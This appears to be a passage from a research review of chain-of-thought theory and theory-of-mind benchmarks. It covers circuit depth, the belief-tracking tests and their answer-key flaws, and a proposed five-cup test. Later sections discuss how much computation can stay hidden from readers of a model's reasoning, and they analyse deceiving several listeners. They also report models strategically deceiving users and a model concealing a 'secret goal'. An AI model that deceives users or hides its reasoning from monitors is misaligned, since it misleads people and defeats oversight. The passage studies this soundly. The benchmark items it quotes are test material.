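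### Learning to write a useful chain

The theorems about chain length show that suitable settings exist, but not that training finds them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which chains a model can learn from short examples and then continue correctly on longer ones. They used C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting how often things occur in a text. Earlier work had shown that, under an idealised model of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can solve.

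Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can produce every step of a chain from a fixed vocabulary, then the whole problem is in TC0. Under this model of training, a chain for five cups would therefore fail to generalise from some arbitrarily long training lengths, unless TC0 = NC1. A linear chain can express the solution, but a model trained on short shuffles may not extend it to long ones.

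They trace the difficulty to copying an item from an arbitrary place in the text and finding the latest of several matching entries. Keeping the record for the cups requires both operations, because the model has to find the next swap in the story and each person's most recent entry.

The proposed remedy for the first problem is to label each place with its own signpost token, such as a number. For the second, the model writes changes instead of values. For example, Ann's four entries would become "1 to 2", "2 to 3", "3 to 4" and "4 to 1". The model can then find her current belief by counting arrivals and departures, without working out which entry came last. Position 1 has two arrivals, including the start, and one departure, while positions 2, 3 and 4 have one of each, so Ann thinks the ball is at 1. With an unlimited supply of signposts, chains of this kind can simulate any Turing machine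 and still generalise under the idealised model of training. A real model has a limited context window, so it needs only a limited supply.

The experiments used six-layer transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 or 50 elements and tested on sequences up to twice as long. For rearrangements of five objects, chains with signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results. For parity, recording changes was enough to reach twice the training length, while an ordinary chain failed. Signposts also generally helped three existing language models given examples in the prompt, especially on longer problems.

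*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach transformers to use a chain of thought on a task that involves tracking permutations. Kraus and colleagues point out that this proof also requires a growing supply of labels for individual steps. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct final answer without providing a correct chain to imitate, so the model has to find a useful chain itself. Merrill and Sabharwal left open how well such training would let models use the power of their chains.

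### Where chains help in practice

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares direct answers with written reasoning in three small and mid-sized models. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
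| MATH (competition maths) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The maths problems also became harder to answer without a chain of thought as the number of steps grew. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy without a chain of thought fell from 54% on one-step problems to 7% on those with seven or more steps. With a chain of thought, it fell only from 98% to 93%. The group with seven or more steps contained just 14 problems, but the pattern was the same on MATH.

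The study also predicted that chains of thought would hurt performance on shallow tasks such as MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but this prediction failed. Performance clearly dropped only on programming, and the drop remains unexplained. Models could write up to 256 tokens of code even in the direct condition, so the programming comparison does not isolate the effect of a chain.

The results fit the idea that chains of thought help when each step depends on the one before. They also fit the simpler explanation that more computation helps, because a model that writes more tokens also runs more forward passes. None of the tests involved beliefs, but if the pattern carries over to them, chains should help much more with a long shuffle than with a Sally-Anne story, where the answer takes only a couple of lookups.

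*DEL-ToM* (2025) applies chain of thought directly to belief tracking. It treats each sentence of a story as an event in dynamic epistemic logic and has the language model write a belief trace, a record of how the characters' beliefs change with each event. A second model, trained for this purpose, scores each step of several candidate traces, and the method uses the scores to choose a trace. Suppose one trace for the cups ends with "Cal 2" and another with "Cal 1", the ball's true position. A good scorer would give a low score to the step in the second trace that wrongly records the true position as Cal's belief.

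This selection makes errors less likely to remain, but it does not let a trace represent more possibilities. It also requires generating more entries, 3,200 for eight traces of 400, though a computer can generate the traces in parallel.

### Opaque serial depth

If long calculations have to pass through written text, people can read part of the reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can do without writing anything readable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between two readable points, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. In an ordinary transformer, it is the depth of one forward pass.

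Researchers calculate a model's depth by describing the model as a circuit. Each gate applies a simple function to one number, or combines two numbers with an operation such as addition or multiplication. The model's depth is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has a size polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this size limit, every model would look shallow, because the circuit could store a giant table of answers.

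For example, take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs over two rounds, and applies the activation function, which takes 4 steps. The output layer multiplies and adds, which takes 3 steps, so the total is 9.

Nobody can search every possible circuit for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of the circuit that the architecture describes, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Here are the results for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens.

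| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum input length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8·log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10·log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16·log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20·log₂ T | 11,662 |

These numbers are upper bounds on the serial steps a model can perform without chain of thought. The largest model can't necessarily follow 11,662 swaps, because each step is a single arithmetic operation, and just adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps. A shallower circuit might also compute the same function. The researchers' automatic calculator, for example, gives 14,856 for the largest model only because it describes the same computation less efficiently. Training also may not make good use of the available depth, as Olmo 3's chance-level scores on the hardest StateBench problems suggest.

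Changing the architecture can greatly raise the bound. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, and C is the number of steps in the chain of thought.

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain | L·(log T + log D) |
| Model with recurrent layers | (L + T)·log D |
| Transformer whose chain consists of unreadable vectors | L·C·(log T + log D) |
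| Model that keeps unreadable memories between uses | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

Doubling the input adds only 20 steps to the bound for Gemma 3 27B. If the model had recurrent layers, the part of the bound that depends on input length would double. Recurrent layers let a hybrid model follow five cups without a chain of thought, so it doesn't need to write down anything that a person could check.

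### When the record is wrong or unused

A written record can contain mistakes. If a model gets each entry right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a record of 400 entries for ten people is completely correct only about 67% of the time. But an answer about Cal depends only on Cal's 40 entries, which are all correct about 96% of the time. Keeping the records separate stops an error about one person from spreading to the others. An error in Cal's record persists through any number of swaps, but an event that overwrites the record, such as Cal looking under the right cup, removes it.

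A more serious objection is that a model may not rely on the reasoning it writes. The theory only partly resolves this. If a problem fits into one forward pass, as a short false-belief story does, the model can find the answer without the written reasoning, which may then have no effect on the answer. If a problem requires more sequential steps than a forward pass allows, some intermediate results must pass through the tokens, but the ordinary meaning of the words need not express them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide computation in text that looks normal.

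They give two reasons to expect readable chains for now. Models learn to write by imitating people, so their words should mostly mean what people mean by them. In experiments they cite, models also struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they needed a chain to do the task well. They add that training on difficult problems also rewards chains for being useful, and that imitation would become a weaker reason to expect readable chains if developers greatly increased such training.

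In earlier experiments cited by Li and colleagues, a prompt could help even when its example reasoning contained wrong steps. A model can therefore benefit from the form of an example without relying on its content, but the experiments do not settle whether the model relies on the chain of thought it generates.

Editing the record would be a more direct test. After the third swap, researchers could change "Cal 2" to "Cal 5" and let the model continue. The last swap exchanges 1 and 4, so the model's final answer for where Cal thinks the ball is should be 5 if it relies on its record, or 2 if it works out the answer again from the story.

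## What theory-of-mind tests measure

A low score on a theory-of-mind test is evidence of a limit on sequential computation only if the questions require many sequential steps. Almost none of the questions in the best-known tests do, because the story states the object's new location each time it moves, and a fixed number of layers can look up the last move a character saw. Models still get many of these questions wrong, so most of the errors need another explanation.

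### Five tests and their events

Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel released the theory-of-mind test ToMi in 2019. In an item that Huang and colleagues reproduce, Benjamin, Isabella and Hannah are in a workshop, where some pyjamas are in a bottle. Isabella moves the pyjamas to a drawer, Benjamin and Isabella leave, and Benjamin comes back. A model asked where Benjamin thinks Isabella will look for the pyjamas should answer "the drawer", because both saw the move. *UserHarness* (2026) presents a method that solves ToMi exactly, mainly by translating each story into the right person, object and last observed location.

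*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended this design to fourth-order questions and added lies. In one story, five people are in a workshop with a pear in a red chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, and then Charlotte and Benjamin leave. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves, and Isabella puts it back in the red chest. Outside, Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer. Each question offers 15 possible answers, so guessing is right about 7% of the time (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026).

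FANToM (2023) uses conversations instead of object moves. For example, Nina might step out while her friends discuss a new dog's name, then return after they have changed the subject. The questions are about what Nina believes, who has heard the name, and who could answer a question about it.

ExploreToM generates new stories. In one, Beth salts an apple while Diane watches in secret. A question about this story might be whether Anne thinks Charles knows the apple is salted.

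The fifth test comes from *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). It has seven handwritten stories about social situations, each with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel and ten about facts. The paper omits the stories to keep them out of training data.

| Test | People per story | Highest order | Length | Events |
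|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2.75 on average | 2 | about 9 lines | people come and go, objects move |
| Hi-ToM | 5 | 4 | about 26 lines | the same, plus public and private lies |
| FANToM | several | 2 | can exceed 1,000 tokens | people leave and rejoin a conversation |
| ExploreToM | 2 to 4 | 2 | up to 15 actions | moves, changes to objects, conversations, secret or distracted witnesses |
| Street and colleagues' test | 3 to 5 | 6, counting the reader | about 200 words | social situations |

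The events in the first four tests are overwriting events. Aiden's lie names a place, so a listener who believes it replaces one place with another. A remark in FANToM adds a fact to what its listeners have heard. Secret witnesses in ExploreToM make the order of names in a nested belief matter, but each belief is still a single state. Street and colleagues' stories have no formal list of events, and the statements about them require recall and inference about motives, not long chains of updates.

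None of the five tests focuses on permuting events or on ambiguous events that leave a character with several possibilities. MindGames (Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould, 2023) comes closer to testing ambiguous events because it draws its problems from dynamic epistemic logic.

### How many events a question really involves

A question can be easier than the number of names in it suggests. You et al. measure a question's "effective order". For each successively longer part of the chain of names, they find the latest event that settles the belief, then count the distinct events.

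The marble story with Sally, Anne and Ben shows the difference. "Where does Ben think Anne thinks the marble is?" has effective order two, because Ben's own belief comes from the move to the drawer and his view of Anne's belief comes from the earlier move to the box. "Where does Anne think Ben thinks the marble is?" has effective order one, because Anne's own belief and her view of Ben's belief both come from the move to the box, so a reader who ignores Ben and reports Anne's own belief still answers correctly.

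When You and colleagues applied this measure to the hardest questions in existing tests, few had the order on their label.

| Test | Order on the label | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM (location questions) | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

When a layer of belief collapses in Hi-ToM, the usual reason is that the person it adds to the chain saw the same event as the people before them. Other layers collapse because people left at different times but nothing moved in between, or because one statement settled several layers at once. For 85% of fourth-order questions, the right answer matches the object's true location or the answer to a shorter question.

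Street et al. count the reader and every mental-state verb when they label a statement's order, so their "sixth-order" statements contain chains of only three or four mental states. You et al. found no statement in the test with an effective order above three. In 10 of the 21 true statements with chains of at least three mental states, the story states the nested mental state outright.

This weakens the test's best-known result, in which GPT-4 scored 93% on sixth-order statements and human adults scored 82%. The gap is six answers out of 56, which Street and colleagues did not find statistically significant. Overall, GPT-4 scored 89% and humans 90%. The result is still informative about the forward pass, because the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of words such as "true" and "false", without letting the model write any reasoning first.

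HopToM (You et al.) is designed to test nested beliefs without these shortcuts. Its 1,000 questions range from first to fifth order, and each name in a question adds a different event. But the questions still fall within the overwriting class. The answer is the place that the latest event known to the whole chain assigned to the object, and a solver can find that event with one search per name. Longer stories do not require more layers, so the TC0 limit does not explain a model's failure on a fourth-order HopToM question.

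### Scores then and now

Scores on the older tests have risen a great deal. The table shows early results and the best recent results from the studies discussed here. The last column gives results for methods that make a model build an explicit record of what each person perceived.

| Test | Early score | 2026 model with chain of thought | Best with an added method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | GPT-4: 58% direct, 60% with chain of thought | Gemini 3 Flash: 92% | 100% |
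| FANToM | GPT-4o: 45% with chain of thought | GPT-5.4: 88% | 98% |

The FANToM scores cover different selections of questions, which may explain part of the increase. Yi and colleagues give human accuracy on FANToM as 87.5%. Even small models can come close to solving ToMi. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ToMi score rose from 68% to 95% after Sclar and colleagues trained the model on ExploreToM stories.

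ExploreToM has no fixed level of difficulty, because its program searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. When ExploreToM was released in 2024, GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on one type of story, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0% on another. Each model was also tested on a random sample of all belief questions about the stories built against it, including second-order questions that the search had not targeted. GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 57%.

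Recent results without written reasoning are harder to find, but HopToM reports them for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows their average accuracy. "Reasoning mode" means the models' built-in extended thinking. The paper reports averages for this mode only at the two highest orders.

| Order | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought prompt | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
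| 1 | 73.5% | 90.3% | |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% | |
| 3 | 43.6% | 49.8% | |
| 4 | 20.0% | 39.3% | 60.5% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 34.8% | 57.9% |

The direct-answer results cover prose stories and scripted dialogues, while the chain-of-thought results cover only the prose stories. Chain-of-thought reasoning helps at every order, but frontier models still get about 40% of the hardest questions wrong. People find them difficult too, answering 33% of the questions correctly in a small pilot study where they could not reread the stories.

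Scores for the same model on the same test can also differ widely between papers. With chain of thought, Gemini 3 Flash scored 92% on Hi-ToM in Lei and colleagues' study and 71% in You and colleagues'. Lei and colleagues' own method scored 98.5% with that model in their study, but 67.5% when You and colleagues ran it.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of the difference. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, with different instructions, and for 138 of its 600 questions the key gives the two copies different answers. These include 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A solver that always gives the same answer to the same question can score at most 88.5% across both copies. The best result in You and colleagues' study, 87.6%, may therefore be close to the maximum.

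### Counting states

Huang and colleagues proposed a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how any model performs. It counts the states a reader has to track:

complexity = T + τ·(sum of T′ over everything else)

T is the number of state changes for the object or belief in question, T′ is the corresponding number for another object or belief, and τ is a discount for changes that turn out not to matter. Huang and colleagues counted these changes by hand in 50 problems from each of five tests and set τ between 0.05 and 0.2. The last column below uses τ = 0.1.

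| Test | Relevant states | Other states | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQa (everyday social situations) | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.1 |
| MindGames | 1.22 | 5.24 | 1.7 |
| ToMi | 2.62 | 4.27 | 3.0 |
| Adv-CSFB (altered false-belief stories) | 3.24 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| FANToM | 2.44 | 59.42 | 8.4 |

In one study, the average error rate of four models using chain of thought correlated strongly with complexity. The study also tested a method that splits a story into pieces and asks the model to describe everyone's beliefs after each one. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best number of pieces was close to the number of relevant states.

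Five tests are too few to show that the count causes the difficulty. FANToM ranks highest only because of its irrelevant states, so the correlation could partly reflect the length of its conversations. Huang and colleagues also report chain-of-thought accuracy of 55% on MindGames and 63% on ToMi, although MindGames has the lower count. If ambiguity is what makes MindGames hard, a count of state changes would not measure it.

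The count also doesn't distinguish between kinds of events. Ten moves of a marble count the same as ten swaps, although only the last move determines where the marble is.

Yi and colleagues make the more basic objection that the number of states depends on the observer. In their example, a human looking at a Picasso portrait sees a face, while an equally intelligent alien that has never encountered a face might see only a collection of shapes and have many more things to track. A state count is therefore well defined only after someone has fixed a vocabulary of objects and events. This matters less for ToMi, whose short list of events fixes the vocabulary, than for stories that rely on knowledge of culture or professions.

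### Handing the bookkeeping to a program

Yi and colleagues built PDDL-MIND in 2026 to find out how much of a test's difficulty comes from bookkeeping. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a formal language that describes each action by what must be true before it and what it changes. A language model translates a story into a starting state and a list of actions. An ordinary program then checks and carries out each action, and the model answers the question from the resulting record. The system needs three model calls per question.

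Another tested version gives the model the translated actions but not the program's record of states. The results below are for GPT-4o. MMToM-QA has one person acting in a household, and MuMa-ToM has several people acting and talking.

| What the model works from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text, with chain of thought | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Translated actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
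| Translated actions and verified states | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| Human accuracy | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure how well a model reads events and keeps track of states, rather than how well it reasons about beliefs. Reading seems to matter more, since translating the story into actions raised accuracy by 16 to 38 points, while the program's record added another 5 to 11. (The first FANToM figure averages a slightly different mix of questions, but the gap is large.) The translated actions, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling, mostly set facts directly. The program therefore removes mistakes in computations that a fixed number of layers could perform, so its success is not evidence of a depth barrier.

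Of the 40 remaining errors inspected, 13 came from a wrong or incomplete record. In one, the translation listed a kitchen cabinet as a location instead of a container, so the program rejected the action of opening it, and the final record did not show that the character had looked inside any cabinet. The other 27 were errors of reasoning from a correct record, like the one about Karen's chips, and made up about 8% of questions on the two household tests.

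### Why models fail

One explanation for poor scores is that models run out of sequential steps. The HopToM results partly fit this explanation, since fourth-order accuracy is three times as high in reasoning mode as with direct answers. However, reasoning also gives a model more computation of every kind and another chance to identify who was present. The pattern across orders fits less well, since GPT-5.4 with chain of thought scored 60% on second-order Hi-ToM questions but 71% on fourth-order ones. If each extra name in a question used up scarce steps, accuracy should have kept falling.

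In ExploreToM, adding people to a story did not make it harder for models when the number of important events stayed the same, though the paper tested only two to four people. ExploreToM also compared questions whose answer depends on the person with questions that everyone in the story would answer the same way. GPT-4o got 58% of the first kind right and 37% of the second, and two other models showed a similar gap. The models therefore had trouble following the events even when everyone held the same belief.

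There is stronger evidence that models misread who saw what. In the ToMi item about the pyjamas, GPT-4 wrote in its chain of thought that Benjamin had left before Isabella moved them, but in the story he leaves afterward. On FANToM, Lei and colleagues traced most of their method's remaining errors to similar mistakes, such as assuming that someone who heard the end of a conversation had heard all of it.

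Two experiments separate this kind of mistake from errors in updating beliefs. Lei and colleagues' method, which works through the story from each person's perspective in turn, normally uses a program to update the facts. When they had the language model do the updating instead, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Leaving out the explicit record of facts, which includes where everyone is, lowered accuracy by up to 11 points. The reverse experiment, by You and colleagues, used a program to answer 90 HopToM questions from records of who saw and knew about each event. The program answered 73% correctly when models had written the records, and 100% when the records were correct.

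When You and colleagues asked models to search the records for the right one themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, but Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 34% and 29%. Misreading the story is therefore a large part of the problem for every model, and weaker models also have trouble using a record once they have it.

Test results also depend on wording. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to standard false-belief stories could flip GPT-3.5's answers. One such change would be to make the box transparent, so that Sally can see the marble inside. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) cites Ullman's work as evidence that models' theory of mind is not fully robust. Memorising a test's wording can also raise a model's score. Huang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 could complete 52% of sampled ToMi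 problems and 35% of FANToM problems word for word, though they found no clear effect of memorisation on which prompting method worked best.

Rewording a test does not always make it harder. When Sclar and colleagues had a language model turn bare lists of events into full stories, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose by 12 points. The rewriting had sometimes made characters' thoughts explicit. Testing a model on several wordings of the same events is therefore a better check on brittleness than testing it on a single rewritten version.

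Some apparent errors may come from the tests' own assumptions. Hi-ToM's instructions tell the model that everyone tends to lie, but also that people tend to trust anyone who left the room after they did. In one story, Charlotte left before Aiden, so she should believe Aiden's claim that the pear is in the blue drawer. A reader who took the warning about lies seriously would expect her to doubt it, so the correct answer depends on the test's convention rather than on how beliefs usually work.

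ToMi has a similar problem. A solver by You et al. matched the answer key on all 550 second-order questions marked as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the other 1,448. This mismatch fits earlier reports of inconsistent labels. Human checks can reveal such problems. In ExploreToM, human answers agreed with the key on 99% of questions about bare lists of events and 89% of questions about the full stories.

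### A test of the theoretical limit

A test of the sequential limit would need long runs of permuting events, with observers who miss some of them. It would also have to vary the numbers of people and events separately. The five-cup game can provide all of this.

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Kind of event | placing the ball under a named cup, or swapping two cups |
| Number of cups | 4, 5 or 8 |
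| People with different viewing histories | 1, 3, 10 or 30 |
| Events seen by the person in question | 4, 16, 64 or 256 |
| How the story gives the observers | a list after each event, or entrances and exits |
| Reasoning | none, filler tokens, or written |

Every story should contain the same 30 names. In the simplest version, all 30 people see the same events, so their beliefs form a single record. In the hardest, each person misses a different set of events. The number of records can then vary while the text stays almost the same length. The total number of events should also stay fixed as the number that the person whose belief is tested sees varies, because the number seen determines the depth needed to track that belief.

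The test must also be able to tell a model that tracks beliefs from one that tracks only the ball. Suppose there are five cups and each swap picks one of the ten pairs at random. If someone's belief is right, the next swap that person misses makes it wrong with probability 4/10, since four pairs include the ball's position. If the belief is wrong, a missed swap makes it right with probability 1/10. Swaps the person does see never change whether the belief is right. After j missed swaps, the belief is therefore right with probability

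0.2 + 0.8·(½)ʲ

A model that reports the ball's true position, rather than where the person believes it is, scores 60% when the person has missed one swap but only 22.5% when they have missed five. With five or more missed swaps, its score is little better than the 20% expected from guessing. With 400 questions for each combination of settings, the sampling error at that level is about 4 percentage points either way.

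The explanations then predict different results.

| Cause of the errors | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Too few sequential steps | Accuracy falls as the person sees more swaps, but not as the person sees more placements; written reasoning helps and filler tokens do not |
| Too little width | Accuracy falls as the number of different viewing histories grows, mainly when the question comes after the story |
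| Misreading who saw what | Listing the observers helps with both swaps and placements |
| Brittle wording | Accuracy changes when the words change and the events do not |
| Unstated assumptions | Stating the rules in full removes the errors |

Comparing four cups with five tests the theory most directly, because only the five-cup version is NC1-complete. If accuracy falls equally for both, the likely cause is what the models learned, not the boundary between TC0 and NC1. Another version could add ambiguous events, such as a swap that Cal only partly sees, and ask for every place he thinks the ball might be.

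The condition without reasoning requires access to a model's immediate answer. Street and colleagues could not test Gemini because its interface did not provide token probabilities, so open models would be the safest choice for this condition.

No published test seems to combine swaps with observers who miss some of them. StateBench has swaps but no observers, and the shuffled-object problems in BIG-Bench Hard require tracking who holds what, but not what anyone believes. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026) uses those problems alongside ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, but as separate tasks. ExploreToM could probably be extended, since its program already handles secret and distracted witnesses. Its belief updates are written by hand for each kind of action, and the update for a swap would have to apply to each witness's own record.

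## What deceiving several people requires of a model

A liar has to use what someone believes to decide what to say, while a model taking a theory-of-mind test only has to report it. In the event-and-observer model, a speaker deceives a target by acting so that the target's belief differs from the truth. To do this deliberately, the speaker needs records of the true state and the target's current belief, and a way to work out how a statement would change that belief.

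Whether a statement misleads the target depends on what they already believe, as well as on whether it is true. In the five-cup story, the ball ends at position 1, but Cal thinks it is at 2 because he missed two of the swaps. Suppose Ann truthfully tells him that he missed a swap of cups 2 and 3, but doesn't mention the other one. He reworks the sequence and concludes that the ball is at 3. If she instead tells him, falsely, that someone has just swapped cups 1 and 2, he correctly concludes that it is at 1.

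A model can also mislead people without tracking any beliefs, for example by always naming the wrong box. That works on anyone who trusts the model, but a model following such a fixed rule could not pick out the half-truth that sends Cal to cup 3.

### Characters who lie and models that mislead

Language models often write lies because the stories they continue contain liars. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. Linda is deceived, but the reader is not, because the story reveals David's motive. By contrast, Nguyen cites experiments by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn in which language models under pressure strategically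 deceived their own users.

A limit on computation applies equally to a lie in a play and a lie in a real chat, because a model takes the same steps to work out the liar's next word if the dialogue is the same. The real chat may be harder in another way. A narrator can state what a character knows, but a model has to infer a user's beliefs from a few messages.

This fits the view Jacob Andreas argued for in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), that a model predicting text can infer and represent the beliefs, goals and other properties of the agent who probably wrote it. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, which play characters without being any of them. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the distinction with a model that tells a user it likes them. On this account, the model is not lying, because it is working out what a certain character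 would say, and if the character were Darth Vader it would threaten the user instead.

Marks and colleagues apply this view to AI assistants. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the characters, but more questionable to attribute them to the model. A model that misleads its user would then be writing an Assistant who misleads. In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips and that it would keep the conversation off the subject, then gave the user an ordinary answer. They think the model took this goal from fiction about AI, because its later training is unlikely to have encouraged it.

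Work cited by Marks and colleagues also provides evidence from inside models. Adly Templeton and others found directions in a model's activations that respond to people being secretive or sarcastic in ordinary text. Strengthening those directions made the Assistant secretive or sarcastic too.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the model has any agency beyond the Assistant's. If it did, it would have to keep one more set of goals and beliefs separate from the Assistant's and the user's.

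Writing about Linda and David requires a model of both characters and, as Marks and colleagues point out, of the story's implied author. They do not say how many minds a model can handle at once. The lookback experiments suggest the number can be small in practice, since the models tested had trouble with three characters when the story specified who could see whom.

A character also cannot do more computation than the model that writes it. Astral Codex Ten retells janus's story of a user who got a poor answer from GPT, then a good one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer. Such a prompt can bring out an ability the model already has, but it doesn't add layers. If the character is a master liar whose next sentence depends on a long series of steps, the model has to compute those steps within its layers or write some of them down.

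### One liar and three listeners

Suppose Eve has hidden a ring in a drawer. In separate private conversations, she tells Ann that it is in the safe, then Bob that it is in the car, then Cal that it is in the garden. All three believe her, and each assumes that she told the others the same thing. Ann and Bob then compare stories while Eve listens.

| Event | Ann thinks the ring is | Bob thinks it is | Cal thinks it is | Who knows the stories differ |
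|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve talks to Ann | in the safe | – | – | – |
| Eve talks to Bob | in the safe | in the car | – | Eve |
| Eve talks to Cal | in the safe | in the car | in the garden | Eve |
| Ann and Bob talk | uncertain | uncertain | in the garden | Eve, Ann, Bob |

Before Ann and Bob talk, Eve needs four records, one of the ring's true place and one each of where Ann, Bob and Cal think it is. She does not have to store their six second-order beliefs, because each person thinks the other two share his or her own belief.

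Once Ann and Bob talk, this shortcut fails, because each now knows what Eve told the other but neither knows what Eve told Cal. Eve therefore needs a yes-or-no entry for each ordered pair of listeners, recording whether the first knows what she told the second. Three listeners require six entries, and with five possible hiding places, the whole record takes about 15 bits. For ten listeners, the record holds 11 places and 90 entries and takes about 116 bits, a tiny fraction of what one of a model's vectors can hold.

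The nested beliefs determine what Eve can safely say next. If Ann asks where the ring really is, Eve could answer that she moved it from the safe to the car after she and Ann spoke. This fits what Ann and Bob heard, in the order they heard it. Saying that she moved it from the car to the safe would fail as soon as Ann and Bob compared when Eve had spoken to them.

Eve can do even better by saying that she later moved the ring again, from the car to the garden. If Ann believes this and tells Bob, all three will think the ring is in the garden, and nothing Cal says will contradict it. The lie works like an overwriting event because it replaces three different beliefs with one. To find it, Eve has to consider what Ann knows about Bob's story and might later learn about Cal's.

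Ann might also stay suspicious but pretend to be convinced. Eve would then be wrong about what Ann believes. A model playing only Eve could make the same mistake, but a model writing the whole story would have to store both what Ann thinks and what Eve thinks Ann thinks.

### How many steps each reply takes

If the text reveals every conversation, the model needs a fixed number of sequential steps to work out Eve's reply to Ann. It finds what Eve last told Ann, whom Ann has talked to since, and what Eve told those people. It can then check every possible hiding place against all of this at once. Additional listeners require more parallel checks but no more layers. Lying to one trusting listener is even simpler, because the model only has to look up the true place and name another.

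If listeners pass on whatever they currently believe, the number of rounds needed to work out what Ann thinks can grow to about log n, as it did when people swapped beliefs through a go-between.

Eve may also not know who has talked to whom. Three listeners form three pairs, and each pair may or may not have compared stories, so there are 2³ = 8 possibilities. With ten listeners, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possibilities. If people repeat only what Eve told them, she only needs to consider Ann's own conversations when she talks to Ann. If people also repeat what others told them, Ann may have heard Cal's story from Bob, and Eve can no longer consider each pair separately.

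Choosing a lie can be harder than tracking the witnesses' beliefs. Suppose Eve's cover story has many yes-or-no details, such as whether she was at home and whether the car was in the drive, and each witness saw something that rules out one combination of a few details. The truth fits what every witness saw, but Eve needs a different story that also fits and in which she did not take the ring. Deciding whether one exists is a version of the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, even a model that writes a chain of thought of polynomial length cannot always find such a story.

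A model can therefore tell a simple lie without a written chain of thought. It should need one to keep up a long deception of many people whose beliefs depend on each other, at least once the chains of gossip are too long for its layers to track.

### Planning a deception in one forward pass

People who worry about deceptive AI disagree about whether a model could plan a deception within a single forward pass. Sceptics point out that transformers cannot multiply arbitrarily long numbers in one pass, because the number of additions grows with the number of digits while the number of layers stays fixed. They find it implausible that such a network could reason that deceiving the user now would bring it power later, and choose its next word accordingly. Training also rewards correct multiplication much more directly than it rewards deception.

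Their opponents reply that this kind of reasoning takes only about six steps, far fewer than long multiplication. They add that models already predict what a liar in a transcript will say next, which would be hard to explain if the necessary reasoning took more steps than a model's layers can perform.

The sceptics' example does not support their conclusion, because the additions can happen in parallel even as their number grows. To multiply two n-bit numbers, a circuit can compute all n² products of single bits at once with AND gates. This leaves n shifted numbers to add, and threshold circuits can add n numbers in constant depth. Multiplication is therefore in TC0, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it if it has enough filler tokens. William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Barrington proved in the early 2000s that division, another of the sceptics' examples, is also in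 TC0.

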